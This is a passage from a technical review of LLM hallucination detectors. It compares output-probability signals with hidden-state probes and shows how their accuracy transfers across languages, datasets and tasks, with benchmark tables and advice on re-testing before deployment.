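The study may understate the value of output signals because its "normalised entropy" is computed from the top probability at each position, not from the whole next-token distribution, so none of the features is ordinary token entropy. Token probabilities were also lower and more spread out in Arabic, so when the training and test languages differed, the team converted every feature to a standard normal distribution, separately for the training and test data. This removes differences in scale, much as Yeats and colleagues did by comparing each response with altered copies, but it requires a batch of answers from the new language.

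Results across the six seeds reflect randomness in training but not in the choice of test questions, which matters most on HalluScore. Judging by the published F1 scores, only nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers were correct. Its detector scored 0.57 on HalluScore when trained there and 0.72 when trained on Arabic TruthfulQA, but with so few correct answers, either figure could easily be off by 0.1 or more. Alansari and colleagues attribute such improvements to HalluScore's harder and more ambiguous questions, but a shortage of correct training answers could have the same effect.

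### Scores that come from recognising the task

A detector can also look accurate on a mixed dataset without learning much about errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this for RAGTruth, which combines three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a JSON record.

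The first detector tested was ReDeEP, which measures how strongly certain attention heads draw on the source text and how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predictions. For Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.73 overall but only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The overall figure can exceed all three because the tasks have very different hallucination rates. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A detector that gives business descriptions higher scores will therefore correctly rank many pairs of responses from different tasks.

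Dubanowska and colleagues then wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP, 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.714 for a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. They also showed that a detector could learn this shortcut from hidden states, since a logistic regression on the last layer perfectly identified the JSON task that produces these descriptions. Together with ReDeEP's weak scores within each task, these results are good evidence that most of ReDeEP's apparent accuracy came from recognising the task.

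Output signals can fail in the same way. Text that copies names and addresses from a record probably has low entropy, and on RAGTruth such text comes from the task with the most hallucinations. That may be why average entropy did worse than guessing on RAGTruth in the HALT study.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, all had AUROCs close to chance: 0.52 for ReDeEP, 0.55 for SAPLMA, 0.51 for a logistic regression on hidden states and 0.50 for a random forest. The last two figures are harder to interpret because they match the classifiers' average recall over the two classes, which suggests the team may have calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. If so, a shifted threshold could produce a value near 0.5 even if the classifiers still ranked the answers well, as in the Arabic example. The results for ReDeEP and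 SAPLMA don't have this problem.

ReDeEP failed to transfer to new data even though it has only a few settings to tune. With Llama-3-8B, settings tuned on RAGTruth gave an AUROC of 0.50 (chance level) on another dataset, Dolly, compared with 0.62 for settings tuned on Dolly itself. The study included no detector based on token probabilities, so the results don't establish whether output signals would have transferred better or made a combination work on new data.

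### Training on several question sets

HaluNet combines log-probability, entropy and hidden states, and its performance dropped much less when Tong and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. The table shows its AUROC on questions without a passage, with the training datasets across the top.

| Model and test questions | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
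| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Open | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.773 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-Open | 0.810 | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.708 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.821 | 0.816 | 0.894 | 0.893 |

Training on one dataset and testing on another lowered performance by an average of 3 points with Llama and 5 with Qwen. The drop depended on which two datasets were paired. For Qwen's answers to SQuAD, training on NQ-Open worked as well as training on SQuAD itself, while training on TriviaQA lowered performance by almost 5 points.

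Training on all three datasets beat training on the target dataset alone in five of the six rows, by 1 to 4 points. "All three" appears to include the target, so this shows that adding other datasets to the target's labeled data helps, but not that training on varied data helps a detector with unfamiliar kinds of questions.

Performance probably drops only slightly because the three datasets are similar. All of them consist of short factual questions, and the model that wrote the answers also labelled them, so any quirks in its labels carry over from one dataset to the next. RAGTruth and SQuAD differ much more, in both tasks and labelling.

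A transferred detector should also be compared with methods that need no labels. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, HaluNet beat predictive entropy in all 12 cases, although once by only 0.002. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples, beat the transferred HaluNet in every case with Qwen, scoring 0.771 on NQ-Open, 0.825 on SQuAD and 0.863 on TriviaQA. With Llama, it did so only on SQuAD. Tong and colleagues did not repeat the transfer tests with one signal removed, so it is unclear which of HaluNet's inputs transferred.

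### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) offer some evidence on that question in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They added small trainable matrices to each model's layers and a linear probe at the end. The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the right option.

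They compared the predictions with this accuracy and with how concentrated the model's answers were. With *M* options and entropy *H* over them, the concentration is

$$C = 1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model choosing between four cities for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 and the others, including "Canberra", 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17 nats out of a possible 1.39, so the concentration (one minus the ratio of the two) is 0.88, while the accuracy (the probability given to the correct answer) is 0.01. The two measures differ most when the model is confident and wrong, as it is here.

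Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. For Qwen3.5-9B on unseen medical topics, however, the predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and they were far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data, since it used easy multiplication after training on easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication.

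Testing the trained models on other datasets supported this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy more closely than concentration when tested on arithmetic, but followed concentration more closely on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed concentration more closely on every dataset. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more the prediction tended to follow concentration rather than accuracy.

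This suggests that what transfers to new data is largely an estimate of something the output probabilities already measure. The ability to identify confident answers that are wrong, which would make hidden states most valuable as a second signal, seems limited to data similar to the training data. If probes on frozen models behave the same way, they will be closest to redundant with the output probabilities on unfamiliar topics.

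That step is uncertain because Yax and colleagues changed the models, which could then no longer answer questions. An ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged and can use the hidden states of a finished answer. Yax and colleagues also compared correlations without testing whether the predictions added anything to concentration. In CrossHallu, adding hidden states to the probability features still improved detection by 7 points on new questions in the same language, although the probability features were weak.

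### Many tasks under one protocol

Hidden-state detectors may do well on new tasks if new labels are available. Li and colleagues tested this in OpenHalDet, where each trained detector learns from 60% of a dataset and is tested on another 20% of it. The table shows AUROCs for two output-based detectors and two hidden-state probes, averaged over Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Self-evaluation is the P(True) method with the score reversed, so higher values mean a higher risk of hallucination.

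| Task | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.689 | 0.607 | 0.745 | 0.728 |
| Summaries | 0.579 | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| Mathematics | 0.714 | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.790 |
| Science theorems | 0.590 | 0.665 | 0.743 | 0.801 |
| Programming | 0.609 | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.614 |
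| Tool use | 0.769 | 0.685 | 0.892 | 0.891 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.705 | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.738 |

SAPLMA beat perplexity in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task. Its lead was largest on science theorems and tool use, while perplexity had the higher average on multilingual reading. Self-evaluation did better than either probe on programming.

Averaged over whole families, however, detectors scored about the same on Llama-3.2-3B, with 0.665 for methods based on probabilities, 0.661 for those based on text and 0.659 for those with access to internal states. The last group ranges from 0.567 for CCS to 0.755 for MIND, so its average is a poor guide to how well a good probe can perform. None of the probability-based detectors learned from labelled answers, so the probes' lead over them comes partly from training. The benchmark also has no detector that combines token probabilities with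 hidden states, so it can't measure how much either adds to the other.

Some of the datasets are too small to rank detectors. Every AUROC for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA is a multiple of 1/64 or 1/128, which suggests that the test set allows only 64 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. Self-evaluation scored 0.97 on this set and perplexity scored 0.53, and HotpotQA counts for an eighth of the model's question-answering average.

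### What to re-test before a move

A new language model needs a new probe, because the numbers in its hidden states have different meanings and the best layer may differ. Output features can be reused without retraining, but their weights and thresholds may no longer fit, as happened when HALT lost accuracy on Qwen's probabilities. A developer should also check that the new system reports probabilities for the same number of alternatives and at the same stage, either before or after the sampling temperature is applied.

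For a new subject, language or task, the developer needs new labelled answers. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the developer could detect a collapse but not a drop of 0.02. The developer can use these answers to compare the old combination with the probe alone, entropy alone and a trivial rule based on the task or the answer's length. If entropy alone does as well as the combination, it is safer to drop the probe until there are enough labels to retrain it. Each task and language needs its own score, since a pooled AUROC can hide the problem found on RAGTruth.

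The threshold needs to be checked separately, because a detector can rank answers as well as before and still flag nearly all of them. Rescaling the features on unlabelled answers from the new domain may correct this, but the developer should then measure false alarms and missed errors again. It is also useful to score the answers the model gave high probability separately, since a probe can help most there.
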